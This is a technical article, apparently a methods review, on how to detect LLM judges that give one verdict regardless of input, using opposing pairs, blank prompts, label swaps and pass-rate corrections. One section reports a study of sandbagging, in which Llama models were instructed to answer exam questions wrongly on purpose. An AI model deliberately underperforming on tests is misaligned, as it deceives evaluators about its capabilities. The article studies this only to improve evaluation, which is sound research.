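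A judge that finds the conflict when asked about it in a separate query may not have identified it when giving its verdict. In another version of the test, the judge first listed the evidence on each side, then received that list with the request for a verdict. GPT-5.6 Terra had listed opposing evidence before 18 of its 27 remaining one-sided verdicts, and Claude Sonnet 5 before 23 of 33.

Listing the evidence first reduced GPT-5.6 Terra's one-sided verdicts on conflicting claims from 29% to 18%, but raised the rate at which it wrongly called one-sided evidence conflicting from 9% to 20%. In this sample, that removed 17 errors and added 11. Much of the apparent improvement came from the model using the "conflicting" label more often in general.

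Some of the errors may be reasonable verdicts, because the labels treated as correct are doubtful. When two people reviewed 20 of the claims, one thought three should keep the "conflicting" label, and the other thought two different claims should. The judges were also far from giving every claim the same verdict. The experiment does show that accurate quotations from both sides do not guarantee a verdict that reflects them.

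### The same cases in three formats

An evaluator can separate several of these explanations by running the same cases three times. The cases, the labels and their definitions should stay the same, and only the instruction about reasons should change:

1. The judge gives a label and no reason.
2. The judge gives a reason that cites details of the case, and then a label.
3. The judge gives a label, and then a reason that cites details of the case.

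Many recent models write a separate passage of reasoning before their visible reply. If this reasoning is left on, the judge can analyse the case before giving its verdict in all three runs, so comparing them shows little. The evaluator should turn the reasoning off where possible and otherwise save it with the reply.

When reasons are forbidden, the software should let the judge write its full reply. Forcing a verdict from the first token can create a constant preference that the judge doesn't have. Villuri and colleagues found that three Qwen3 judges did not begin with a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. When forced to give one in those cases, they mostly chose whichever answer the prompt showed first. Across all the judges in the study, the forced verdict changed in 89.7% of such cases when the two answers swapped places, compared with 47.5% when the judge wrote its full reply.

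The two label-first runs also serve as a control. A reason written after the label can't change it, so any difference between the two sets of verdicts must come from the wording of the instructions or from randomness. If that difference is as large as the effect of putting the reason first, the order of the fields may not explain that effect.

For each run, the evaluator compares label shares and class-wise recalls, or Youden's J when there are two labels. Label shares alone would have been misleading for GPT-5.6 Terra, whose verdicts became more varied partly because it overused another label.

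The reasons need a separate check. Wang and colleagues measure whether each piece of reasoning can be matched to the input that produced it. They calculate the probability the model assigns to the reasoning given each input in a batch, then count how often the true input gives the highest probability. With 64 inputs, stock reasoning would match its true input about 1.6% of the time (1/64). An evaluator without access to these probabilities could show a person one reason and four cases that received the same verdict, and ask which case the reason belongs to. Someone guessing at random would be right 25% of the time.

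A successful match shows that the model used the case when it wrote the reason. If the verdict came first, the model may have ignored the case when choosing the verdict and used it only to justify the label. Specific reasons after a constant verdict are therefore weak evidence that the verdict depended on the case.

This table lists the most informative combinations of results.

| Result | Likely explanation |
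|---|---|
| One label almost everywhere when the label comes first, but a clearly higher J when the reason comes first | The format kept the judge from working through the case |
| More varied labels when the reason comes first, but J still near zero | The judge has changed how it guesses, or its reasoning is wrong |
| One label in every run, with stock reasons | The judge probably isn't using the case, or a fixed offset outweighs what it finds |
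| One label in every run, with reasons that cite the deciding facts | The judge can find the facts, but its verdict doesn't follow from them |
| Mostly correct verdicts on every label, with empty reasons | The verdicts may be sound, but the reasons are no use for checking them |

When the reason comes first, an evaluator can also test whether the verdict depends on it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) suggests replacing a statement in the reasoning with its opposite. For example, the evaluator changes "the reply gives a dangerous dose" to "the reply gives a safe dose" and lets the judge continue to a verdict. If the verdict stays the same, the statement probably didn't affect it. Another method, from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), is to cut the reasoning short and ask for the verdict early. If the early verdict always matches the final one, the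 rest of the reasoning didn't change it.

An early decision isn't necessarily a fault, because a model may recognise an obviously dangerous reply at once and then explain its verdict accurately. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task, so these tests are most useful on cases the judge gets wrong without reasoning.

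A stricter way to put the reason first is to collect it in a separate step. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026), a judge comparing summaries first writes notes on each one, with quotations from the source. It can't edit these notes later, and it must base its scores and final ranking on them alone. This made the judge's rankings and explanations less sensitive to misleading labels on the summaries. Xu's results suggest this would not fix every judge, since some gave one-sided verdicts even after listing the opposing evidence themselves.

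The label probabilities from the run without reasons are better for checking whether a fixed offset is hiding useful information, because once a judge has written its reasoning, the label mostly repeats a conclusion already in the text. In one of Xu's runs, the judge gave its chosen label a probability of at least 0.99998 every time. Liu and colleagues saw similarly extreme probabilities in their moderation models. They got more useful scores by sampling several pieces of reasoning for each case and averaging the label's probability over them, though using more than about four samples helped little.

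## Which test inputs show whether a model is reading the case?

A model that returns the same verdict for every input gets a perfect score on any test of stability. A good judge may score lower because it sometimes changes its verdict on a borderline case. An evaluator who picks judges by stability alone can therefore end up with a model that gives every case the same verdict.

To test whether a model's verdict depends on the case, an evaluator has to change the fact that should decide the verdict, remove the case from the input, or change what the labels mean.

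### Why stability cannot stand in for responsiveness

Stability (S) is the probability that a verdict stays the same after an irrelevant edit, and responsiveness (R) is the probability that it changes after an edit that should change it. Chen and colleagues construct an artificial judge whose S and R can be set independently, which proves that every combination of values between 0 and 1 is possible. A judge can therefore have an S of 0.99 and an R of 0, so evidence that a judge is stable, however strong, can't guarantee that it is responsive. In a particular judge, however, the two scores are often linked, because a cut-off that makes its verdict harder to change raises S and lowers R.

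Averaging the two scores can hide the problem. With weights λ and 1 − λ, a constant answerer scores λ × 1 + (1 − λ) × 0 = λ, and a judge that changes its verdict after every edit scores 1 − λ. With equal weights both score 0.5, so a pass mark of 0.5 or lower passes both. A pass mark of 0.6 on the same average would reject both, as would any pass mark above 0 on the harmonic mean, which is 0 whenever either score is 0. The proof by Chen and colleagues therefore doesn't establish their conclusion that no single number can distinguish a valid judge from a broken one.

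A single number doesn't show which kind of fault a judge has. A judge with S = 0.95 and R = 0.45 has the same average as one with 0.70 on both, but the first misses more than half of the changes that matter, while the second reacts to 30% of the changes that don't.

There is also a useful baseline. Suppose a judge ignores the case and gives label k with probability q_k. Two of its verdicts then match with probability Σ q_k², whatever the edit was. Its S is Σ q_k² and its R is 1 − Σ q_k², so

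S + R = 1.

A judge that always returns the same verdict scores 1 and 0, and one that flips a fair coin scores 0.5 and 0.5, so both pairs sum to 1. Only a sum above 1 is evidence that the judge responds more to the deciding facts than to irrelevant details.

Chen and colleagues report R only together with S, measured on the same judge with matched edits. If S is below a floor set in advance, they call the judge uninterpretable instead of sensitive, because it may be changing its verdict at random.

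They applied the rule to seven judges, which had to decide whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. The deciding edits either widened a claim, for example from "some" to "all", or made it more confident, for example by deleting "may". The irrelevant edits changed the claim's formatting, style or word order. The judges gave scores, which the researchers turned into verdicts using a cut-off that kept S at 0.90 or higher.

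| Judge | Stability S | Responsiveness R | S + R − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.478 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.376 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.353 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.267 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.151 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.147 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.072 |

The two most stable judges are also the two least responsive. Llama 4 Scout changed its verdict after only 9.3% of the edits that should have changed it, yet it would have tied for first in a ranking by stability alone.

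These judges are mostly small or cheap models, so the figures are weak evidence about the strongest current ones. The high floor on S also lowers R, since more verdicts would have changed under a looser cut-off. A low R doesn't show that a judge gives every input the same verdict, because the judge may give different verdicts to very different claims and still miss the removal of one word. On average, the judges detected 44.5% of strengthened quantifiers but only 21.0% of deleted hedges.

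### Opposing pairs

Opposing pairs, which are nearly identical cases with different correct verdicts, directly measure whether a model's verdict depends on the case. The evaluator submits the two cases in separate conversations and scores the pair as a unit. Software security has many such pairs, because every repaired flaw provides code from before and after the repair.

PrimeVul, a collection of functions (self-contained pieces of program code) written in C and C++, includes a test set of 435 such pairs. Each contains a vulnerable function and its patched version. A model that labels both functions can produce four outcomes:

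- correct, if it flags the vulnerable function and clears the patched one
- both flagged
- both cleared
- reversed, if it clears the vulnerable function and flags the patched one.

A model that always gives the same answer classifies half of the functions correctly but gets no pair right. If it always answers "vulnerable", every pair lands in "both flagged", and if it always answers "benign", every pair lands in "both cleared". Guessing by fair coin flip gets, on average, a quarter of the pairs right and reverses both labels in another quarter.

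The outcomes also give Youden's J. The true positive rate is the fraction of pairs that are correct or both flagged, and the false positive rate is the fraction that are both flagged or reversed. Subtracting one from the other leaves

J = fraction correct − fraction reversed.

In *TREAT*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 26 models on 200 of the pairs and on another 200 functions one at a time. The table shows percentages for five of the models. The last column gives the share of vulnerable functions that each model flagged when given a single function.

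| Model | Correct | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | Flagged when alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.6 | 72.4 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 92.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 14.5 | 1.5 | 81.3 | 2.7 | 13.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.3 | 0.3 | 59.7 | 21.7 | 89.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 13.0 | 1.8 | 37.4 | 47.9 | 9.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.8 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 7.0 | 62.2 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-72B leaned heavily toward opposite labels on the same code. Their accuracy on single functions was similarly weak, at 54.5% and 52.3%, so accuracy alone doesn't reveal this difference. The label Llama 3.1 70B gave most often changed with the format. It flagged 89.1% of vulnerable functions when they were presented alone, but when functions were presented in pairs, it mostly labelled both as not vulnerable.

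GPT-4.1's high score should be read with caution because the models in this test saw both functions at once and labeled them together. A model that assumes exactly one function is vulnerable and guesses which would get half of the pairs right. If the vulnerable function always came first, a model that always answers "first vulnerable, second benign" would get every pair right, so this format is only reliable if the order varies. GPT-4.1's accuracy on single functions was 59.8%.

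When a model sees two texts together, it can also use superficial differences to choose between them. Chen and colleagues found that a simple program that read only surface features such as length and punctuation picked the preferred answer 54.7% to 67.4% of the time on four public sets of answer pairs. A patch often adds a check, which makes the function longer, so a model could do well on PrimeVul pairs by calling the shorter function vulnerable.

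Pinzger, Stengg and colleagues (2026), in *SBVUL*, avoided this by having newer models judge each function separately. One agent (a model that can use tools) explored the function and the surrounding project, then listed suspicious lines. A second agent marked each line as confirmed, ruled out or uncertain, and one confirmed line was enough to flag the function. The table gives the results for 200 pairs, with J calculated from the counts. Two of the rows differ only in how much reasoning Opus 5.5 did.

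| Model | Correct | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, extra-high reasoning | 84 | 103 | 8 | 5 | 0.395 |
| Opus 5.5, medium reasoning | 78 | 99 | 18 | 5 | 0.365 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 59 | 108 | 20 | 13 | 0.230 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 52 | 65 | 74 | 9 | 0.215 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 47 | 36 | 107 | 10 | 0.185 |
| Always "vulnerable" | 0 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair coin (average) | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

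All the models distinguished some pairs, but none got half of them right, and each gave the same verdict to both functions in at least 55.5% of pairs. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has an F1 of 0.684, barely above the 0.667 of a program that always answers "vulnerable", although its J shows that it isn't one. (The paper's text groups Sonnet 5.5 with the models that flag too much, but it cleared both functions more often than it flagged both.)

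The rule for flagging a function explains part of the preference for "vulnerable". Opus 5.5 proposed nearly five suspicious lines per patched function, and each could cause a false alarm. The preference therefore comes from the whole system, and a rule that required stronger evidence might shift it without any change to the model. Pinzger and colleagues ran each setting only once, so differences of a few pairs mean little.

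### When "both flagged" is a reasonable answer

A patched function may contain another, unrecorded flaw, or it may look dangerous to anyone who can't see the rest of the program. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, describe a patched function that requests more memory and then writes to it. GPT-4o flagged the function because the request might fail and leave nowhere to write. The reasoning was sound, but code in another file stops the program when the request fails. The researchers argue that even an expert couldn't judge the function reliably without that file.

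Li and colleagues built 2,000 pairs that include such surrounding code, and the best of 13 models reached 67% accuracy. They also had another model check the explanations, because a model can give the correct label while describing a flaw that doesn't exist. Pinzger and colleagues did the same check and found that Opus 5.5 correctly explained the real flaw at the right line in 73 of the 84 pairs it got right, compared with 42 of 59 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

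For comparison, Pinzger and colleagues also scored pairs with a more lenient rule from Li and colleagues, which counts a flag on a patched function as an error only if the explanation points to the repaired flaw. This raises Opus 5.5's correct pairs from 84 to 151. The rule is useful for testing whether a model understands a particular flaw, but it can't detect single-label bias, because a model that flagged every function could still get every pair right if it stopped citing the flaw once it was repaired.

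A strict failure is also ambiguous, because a repair may alter a single line and a model can read both versions carefully but still miss why the change matters. Including pairs with obvious differences helps separate this kind of failure from label bias. A safety judge that misses a small change in a drug dose may lack the medical knowledge, but one that gives the same verdict to a cake recipe and to instructions for making a nerve agent has a more basic problem. If label probabilities are available, the evaluator can also check whether the dangerous member of each pair gets the higher probability of "unsafe". If it consistently does, this suggests that the model distinguishes the two inputs but a fixed offset toward one label keeps the verdict the same.

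### Making pairs for other tasks

Few tasks come with thousands of repaired cases, so an evaluator usually has to write the pairs. Chen and colleagues used this procedure:

1. One model edits the case.
2. A model from a different family checks that the edit changed the intended feature and nothing else.
3. Three people label the pair without knowing which version is the original or what any model said about it.
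4. The evaluator keeps the pair if most of them agree that the edit had the intended effect, and drops any type of edit on which the annotators often disagree.
5. The judge under test comes from a third family.

Humans need to check the edits because models don't always make the edit they were asked for. Of 288 edits meant to change the correct verdict, only 246 did so according to most annotators. The rate was 58% for edits that turned a single observation into a general rule. If the failed edits had stayed in the test, a judge that correctly kept its verdict would have looked unresponsive.

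Edits meant to be irrelevant can also change a sentence's meaning. To make sentences longer without changing their meaning, the editing model added phrases such as "as is well known", which is itself a claim. For 67.4% of a first batch of 46 padded sentences, most annotators thought the strength had changed. Rewriting the instructions three times did not stop this, but a program that rejected edits containing phrases from a fixed list cut the rate to 10.9%. The annotators still disagreed too often about padding, so Chen and colleagues dropped it from the results.

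### Removing the case

The blank inputs that calibration uses to estimate an offset can also test whether a model is reading the case. The evaluator keeps the instructions and labels, removes the case or replaces it with random words, and compares the verdicts with those for real cases. A model that always returns the same verdict will give the same label to both. A model that does read the case may well favour one label when the case is missing, since "safe" is a sensible verdict on an empty reply. The warning sign is therefore a similar pattern of verdicts on real cases and blanks.

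*Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation* used this comparison to study models told to do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Two small models, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, each answered 2,000 exam questions with ten options, A to J, under one instruction to answer honestly and six different instructions to answer wrongly. The table gives the entropy of the answer letters, divided by its maximum, and the share of the most common letter. An entropy of 1 means the answers were spread evenly across the letters, and 0 means the model always gave the same letter.

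| Instruction | Llama 3: entropy | Top letter (%) | Llama 3.1: entropy | Top letter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer honestly | 0.971 | 14.4 | 0.983 | 15.1 |
| Vague request to do badly | 0.922 | 23.2 | 0.921 | 25.0 |
| Deliberately underperform | 0.696 | 49.6 | 0.597 | 64.3 |
| Imitate a lower level of ability | 0.530 | 53.3 | 0.502 | 72.1 |
| Invert the answer | 0.859 | 32.7 | 0.836 | 28.7 |
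| Find the likely answer, then avoid it | 0.006 | 99.9 | 0.202 | 87.4 |
| Choose the least likely option | 0.803 | 35.5 | 0.621 | 57.4 |

When given the two-step instruction to find the likely answer and then avoid it, both models chose option I almost every time. They had also chosen I every time when the prompt described only the answer format and contained no question. Each model therefore behaved much as if it had seen no question, even though the two-step instruction demanded more thought about the content. The match is looser for Llama 3.1, which chose other letters 12.6% of the time.

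Results depend on the choice of blank prompt, so it helps to try several. A prompt that asked for a random letter, again without a question, produced E every time instead of I. A nonsense question with real answer options produced an almost even spread of answers. An evaluator who had tried only one of these prompts could have missed the match.

The study also measured whether the models did worse on harder questions, as they would if they were using the content. With the instruction to underperform, Llama 3 gave the same letter for half of the questions, but its accuracy still fell as difficulty rose (a correlation of −0.37), so it was still processing the questions. With the two-step instruction, the correlation was close to zero in both models. This adds little evidence about Llama 3, because a model that always answers "I" is right only when the correct option is "I", however hard the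 question is.

The paper suggests four possible causes, but its experiment can't distinguish between them. The models may have been unable to split the instruction into steps, or to remember one answer while choosing another. The instruction may have triggered a default letter, or the compression of the models' weights may have distorted their choices. The experiment tested only one two-step instruction on two related models with 8 billion parameters, and stronger models may follow the same instruction without difficulty.

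### Swapping the question, the order and the labels

A judge that answers "yes" to everything may be biased toward the word itself, the option listed first, or the verdict that "yes" stands for. Asking the opposite question and reversing the order of the options distinguishes most of these biases. The table shows how a judge would answer about an unsafe reply in four versions of the prompt, depending on what determines its answer.

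| What the judge goes by | "Is it safe?" Yes/No | "Is it safe?" No/Yes | "Is it unsafe?" Yes/No | "Is it unsafe?" No/Yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reply itself | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The word "yes" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The option printed first | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| The verdict "safe" | Yes | Yes | No | No |

For a safe reply, the first and last rows would be identical, so swapping the question can't detect a judge that rates every reply safe. The evaluator needs to run all four versions on both members of an opposing pair, which takes eight calls.

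In these prompts, the word "yes" always means agreeing with the question. To separate a bias toward the word from a bias toward agreeing, the evaluator can replace "yes" and "no" with letters, so that A means "agree" in half of the prompts and "disagree" in the other half.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, ran both versions on 20 moral dilemmas. Each dilemma offered a choice between doing harm for a greater good and following a moral rule. Ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, in 23 configurations with different amounts of reasoning, gave 1.35 million answers. The dilemmas have no answer key, but a model that approves of a course of action should not also oppose it.

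Take the word "yes" as an example. Let p₊ be the probability that the model chooses the greater good when "yes" stands for it ("Do you approve?"), and p₋ the probability when "no" stands for it ("Do you oppose?"). Then

- stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1
- pull of the word = p₊ − p₋.

A model that says "yes" to everything has p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0, so its pull is 1 and its stance is 0. A model that always supports the greater good has p₊ = p₋ = 1, so its pull is 0 and its stance is 1. The model says "yes" with probability p₊ to the first question and 1 − p₋ to the second, so its share of "yes" answers across both is (1 + pull)/2.

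Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a pull of −0.91 when "yes" came first, which works out to about 95% "no". When "no" came first, the pull was −0.49, or about 75% "no". The average of the two, −0.70, is the attraction of the word "no". Half the difference, −0.21, is a preference for the option printed last. With letters as labels, the model showed no clear preference for agreeing or disagreeing. It was therefore close to a constant answerer in one version of the prompt because of the word and its position, not because it disliked every proposal. (Some of its answers were unreadable, so the exact figures are less certain.)

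GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning showed the opposite pattern. It looked balanced on yes/no questions, with a pull of −0.08 when "yes" came first. With A and B as labels, it had a pull of +0.42 toward agreeing with whatever the question proposed, so it agreed about 71% of the time. This pull reappeared when Huang used other pairs of labels.

Huang concludes that a yes/no test can hide this attachment. For example, a pull toward the word "no" could be cancelling it out. But the letters also change the format of the question, and the attachment might arise only in that format. Either way, a judge that is balanced with one set of labels may not be balanced with another, so an evaluator should test the labels the judge will actually use.

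### What reasoning changed

Reasoning reduced the largest biases but did not remove them all. Sonnet 4.5's bias shrank from −0.91 to about −0.21, and Claude Haiku 4.5's from −0.74 to about −0.43. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning nearly eliminated the preference for the last option, but the preference for the word remained. GPT-5.6-Luna's yes/no result hardly changed as its reasoning increased, while its bias toward agreeing fell from 0.42 to 0.32 and then to 0.22. Someone who looked only at the yes/no result would have concluded that reasoning made no difference.

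A model may not reason even when asked to. At the low reasoning setting, Sonnet 4.6 used no reasoning tokens in 96.5% of its answers. An evaluator who compares settings should record how many reasoning tokens the model used.

These pulls matter most when a model is undecided. If it strongly favours one course, it chooses that course in every version and the pull disappears. Gemini 3 Flash had small average pulls partly because only three dilemmas were close calls for it, and Huang's statistical model suggests it was quite susceptible on those. A judge tested only on obvious cases could look unbiased for the same reason, so the swapped prompts should include borderline cases.

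Huang also tried removing the labels. The models stated their decisions in their own words, and two other models independently recorded which course of action each had chosen. These two agreed on 99.3% of the answers and never recorded opposite choices. The recorded choices also correlated with the models' numerical ratings of the same courses of action, typically at 0.87. Removing the labels is a promising remedy for a judge whose constant answer comes from a word or a position, though moral dilemmas are a narrow test of it. It would not help a judge that ignores the case, because that judge could repeat the same opinion in free text.

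## How large must the test be, and what follows if the model fails it?

Ten well-chosen cases are often enough to detect a judge that always gives the same verdict. Suppose an evaluator submits five replies known to be safe and five known to be unsafe. A judge that always answers "safe" will mark all ten safe. A judge that correctly labels 90% of safe replies and 70% of unsafe ones would do so with probability 0.9⁵ × 0.3⁵, or about 0.14%. Measuring a judge's accuracy on a rare label takes far more cases.

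### How much do identical verdicts prove?

Evaluators often have only a run of identical verdicts on cases drawn from ordinary use. If a judge uses some other label with probability u on each case, and the cases are independent, it gives n identical verdicts with probability (1 − u)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest u that the run leaves open at 95% confidence:

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n.

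| Identical verdicts | The judge may still use another label up to |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% of the time |
| 60 | 5% of the time |
| 100 | 3% of the time |
| 300 | 1% of the time |

Twenty "safe" verdicts in a row are weak evidence that a judge has single-label bias, because a judge that answers "unsafe" one time in eight would produce such a run about 7% of the time. Even 300 in a row don't prove a fault, since all 300 replies may have been safe.

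The number of cases with the rare label matters most. A judge that catches 20% of unsafe replies will miss all 10 unsafe replies in a test with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. The evaluator needs at least 14 unsafe replies to bring that probability below 0.05, to 0.044. The last column of this table shows how many randomly chosen replies contain the required number of unsafe ones on average, if 1% of replies are unsafe.

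| Share of unsafe replies the judge catches | Unsafe replies needed | Random replies needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 500 |
| 20% | 14 | 1,400 |
| 10% | 29 | 2,900 |
| 5% | 59 | 5,900 |

Collecting cases by their correct label, instead of at random, avoids most of the need for a larger test. Recall for each label and Youden's J stay valid on such a set, but the evaluator has to reweight accuracy, precision and label shares before applying them to ordinary use.

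These numbers are only large enough to show that a judge catches some cases. To measure a recall of about 80% for a label to within 10 percentage points, an evaluator needs roughly 62 cases with that label, or roughly 246 to measure it to within 5 points.

All of this assumes that the cases are independent. If each prompt contributes m replies, and the labels for replies to the same prompt have correlation ρ, then n replies carry about as much information as n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent ones. For example, with a correlation of 0.5, three replies to each of 20 prompts carry about as much information as 30 independent replies, not 60.

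### A perfect result from two cases

A small pilot study shows how a judge can appear to do well on a label when the test contains few examples of it. In *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, Reynolds (2026) gave 18 prompts to each of three small models and collected 54 replies. Many of the prompts tested whether a model can tell an instruction from text that merely quotes one. Reynolds labelled every reply on six questions, and a language-model judge then labelled the same replies.

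The table compares the judge's agreement with Reynolds's labels to the score of a constant judge, which always gives the most common label. The last column counts how many of the less common labels the judge got right.

| Question | Judge (%) | Constant judge (%) | Less common labels found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the model do the task? | 66.7 | 66.7 | 0 of 11 "partial" |
| Did it comply with the policy? | 88.9 | 85.2 | 3 of 7 |
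| Is there a safety risk? | 72.2 | 79.6 | 0 of 11 |
| What type of risk? | 83.3 | 81.5 | 1 of 10 |
| Did it refuse? | 98.1 | 96.3 | 2 of 2 |
| Why did it fail? | 77.8 | 66.7 | 6 of 18 |

The judge's best result seems to be on refusals, where it agreed with Reynolds 98.1% of the time and found the only two refusals in the pilot. A judge that catches 22% of refusals would find both with a probability of 0.05, so the pilot is consistent with almost any recall above 22%.

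The usual error bars hide this problem. Reynolds estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the 18 prompts, and the 95% interval for Cohen's kappa on refusals was 0.76 to 0.79. Reynolds points out that this interval is narrow only because nearly all the replies have the same label, so resampling rarely changes the score. The interval for whether the model did the task was −0.10 to 0.54, too wide to show whether the judge was any better than one that always gives the same verdict.

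The conditions favoured the judge because its prompt described the expected behaviour for each item. The judge was also one of the three models being tested, and Reynolds alone had written the prompts and the correct labels. To check whether these conditions explained the failures, Reynolds reran the grading with three judges, each with and without the description of expected behaviour in its prompt.

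In the best of these runs, Mistral Small 24B agreed with Reynolds on 77.8% of the task labels, 11 points above the constant judge. Yet it never used the label "partial", which was correct for 11 replies. A model can therefore beat the constant judge while never using one of the labels.

### A gain of 34 points that only matched a constant

The constant baseline can also change the meaning of a large improvement. In *What Does a Harness Repair?*, Xu and Chen (2026) used an automatic tool to search for better prompts for Qwen3-14B on questions about ageing. The 3,942 test questions asked which of two people was older, which age band a person belonged to, or whether a person would survive another ten years.

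| Setting | Accuracy (%) | Readable answers (%) | "Yes" on survival questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 20.3 | 56.4 | 16.2 |
| Optimised prompt 1 | 54.0 | 99.7 | 94.6 |
| Optimised prompt 2 | 54.5 | 99.5 | 98.2 |
| Strongest constant answer | 53.9 | 100 | 100 |

Both optimised prompts raised accuracy by about 34 points, and the gain held up on a separate set of questions. The last row shows, however, that the model is only as accurate as a program that never reads the questions. Without that comparison, most readers would call the result a success. Part of the gain came from answers becoming readable. On the survival questions, the optimised prompts also moved the model from mostly "no" to nearly always "yes", and "yes" was correct 84% of the time.

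With the optimised prompts, the model beat the constant on comparing two people's ages but fell below it on age bands, so it wasn't ignoring every question. These differences cancelled out in the total, so detecting them requires a baseline for each task rather than a single pooled one. Given the uncertainty, the model could also have a real advantage of up to about two points over the constant.

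In a later experiment, Xu and Chen decided in advance to count a prompt as better than the constant only if the entire confidence interval for the difference was above five points. They also flagged any prompt for which at least 90% of the readable answers were the most common label. On a test of sentiment in financial news, optimised prompts for two small models met the five-point rule. On yes/no forecasting questions, which Xu and Chen treated as exploratory, the optimised prompts scored within 0.7 points of the constant, and 93.1% to 96.8% of the readable answers were the same label. The 90% threshold suits data like these, where the most common label was correct for roughly 70% of the questions, but it would raise false alarms on data where that label is correct 95% of the time.

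### What a report should contain

A reader can check for single-label bias if the evaluator publishes six things:

- The full confusion table, in counts, with its axes labelled.
- The share of verdicts that carry each label, next to that label's base rate.
- The recall for each label, with the counts behind it. "0 of 10" is more informative than "0%".
- The score of the best constant answer on the same cases, for each task separately. If possible, the evaluator should choose the constant on other data, because picking it on the test set gives it a slight advantage.
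- The number of unreadable outputs for each correct label, and how the software scored them. If most of them come from unsafe replies, dropping them removes the cases that matter.
- The prompt and some raw outputs, drawn at random from each filled cell of the table.

A company that asked a model to judge 100 chatbot replies could report the main results as follows. The model marked all 100 replies safe, and all its outputs were readable. It judged all 90 safe replies correctly but missed all 10 unsafe ones, so at 95% confidence it catches at most 26% of unsafe replies. Its accuracy was 90%, the same as it would have been if the model had answered "safe" without reading the replies.

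*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* recommends that evaluators state whether a figure comes from raw or corrected verdicts, and which sources of randomness its error bars cover. If the judge performs poorly, it advises them to weaken their claims instead of looking for the correction that gives the most favourable result.

### Correcting a pass rate

When a judge makes errors at known rates, an evaluator can work backwards from the pass rate it reports. Here "pass" is the positive label. Write θ for the true share of good replies, t for the judge's true positive rate and s for its true negative rate. The judge passes a fraction t of the good replies and 1 − s of the bad ones, so the observed pass rate is

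p = tθ + (1 − s)(1 − θ).

Collecting the terms in θ gives p = (t + s − 1)θ + (1 − s), and therefore

θ = (p + s − 1) / (t + s − 1).

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. For example, if t = 0.90, s = 0.70 and the judge passes 78% of replies, the estimate is 0.48/0.60, or 80%.

A judge that passes everything has t = 1, s = 0 and p = 1, and the formula becomes

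θ = (1 + 0 − 1) / (1 + 0 − 1) = 0/0.

A judge that fails everything has t = 0, s = 1 and p = 0, which also gives 0/0. This happens because the original equation is true for every θ. For the judge that passes everything, it becomes 1 = θ + (1 − θ), so the observed pass rate is consistent with any true rate from 0% to 100%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explicitly requires t + s − 1 to be non-zero for its result on how the estimator behaves in large samples.

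A nearly constant judge is more dangerous than a constant one, because the formula still returns a number. Suppose a judge passes all of 50 good replies and 9 of 10 bad ones in a set labelled by humans, so that t = 1 and s = 0.1. If it then passes 97% of new replies, the corrected rate is 70%. At 96% the corrected rate is 60%, and at 89% it is −10%. The formula multiplies any error in the observed rate by 1/(t + s − 1), which is 10 here.

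The correction is much safer with a good judge. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied it to a classifier that decided whether points from different reviews were similar. The classifier correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, so the multiplier was only 1.2. The result still depends on the assumption that the error rates are the same for pairs of human reviews, which the labelled set did not include.

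### When the error rates differ between models

The assumption that error rates carry over can fail badly when an evaluator compares two models. In an example from *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. The table gives four estimates of Gemma's lead from that paper.

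| Method | Estimated lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with the same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| Human labels adjusted by the judge | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The raw verdicts ranked the wrong model higher, and correcting them with shared error rates made the error larger. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to use. Only the last method ranked the right model higher with any confidence, though its interval still missed the true value.

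That last method, a form of prediction-powered inference, starts from the human labels:

estimate = human pass rate + λ × (judge's pass rate on new cases − judge's pass rate on the human-labelled cases).

The weight λ depends on how informative the judge is. A constant judge has the same pass rate on both sets, so the bracket is zero and the estimate is just the human pass rate, unaffected by the judge.

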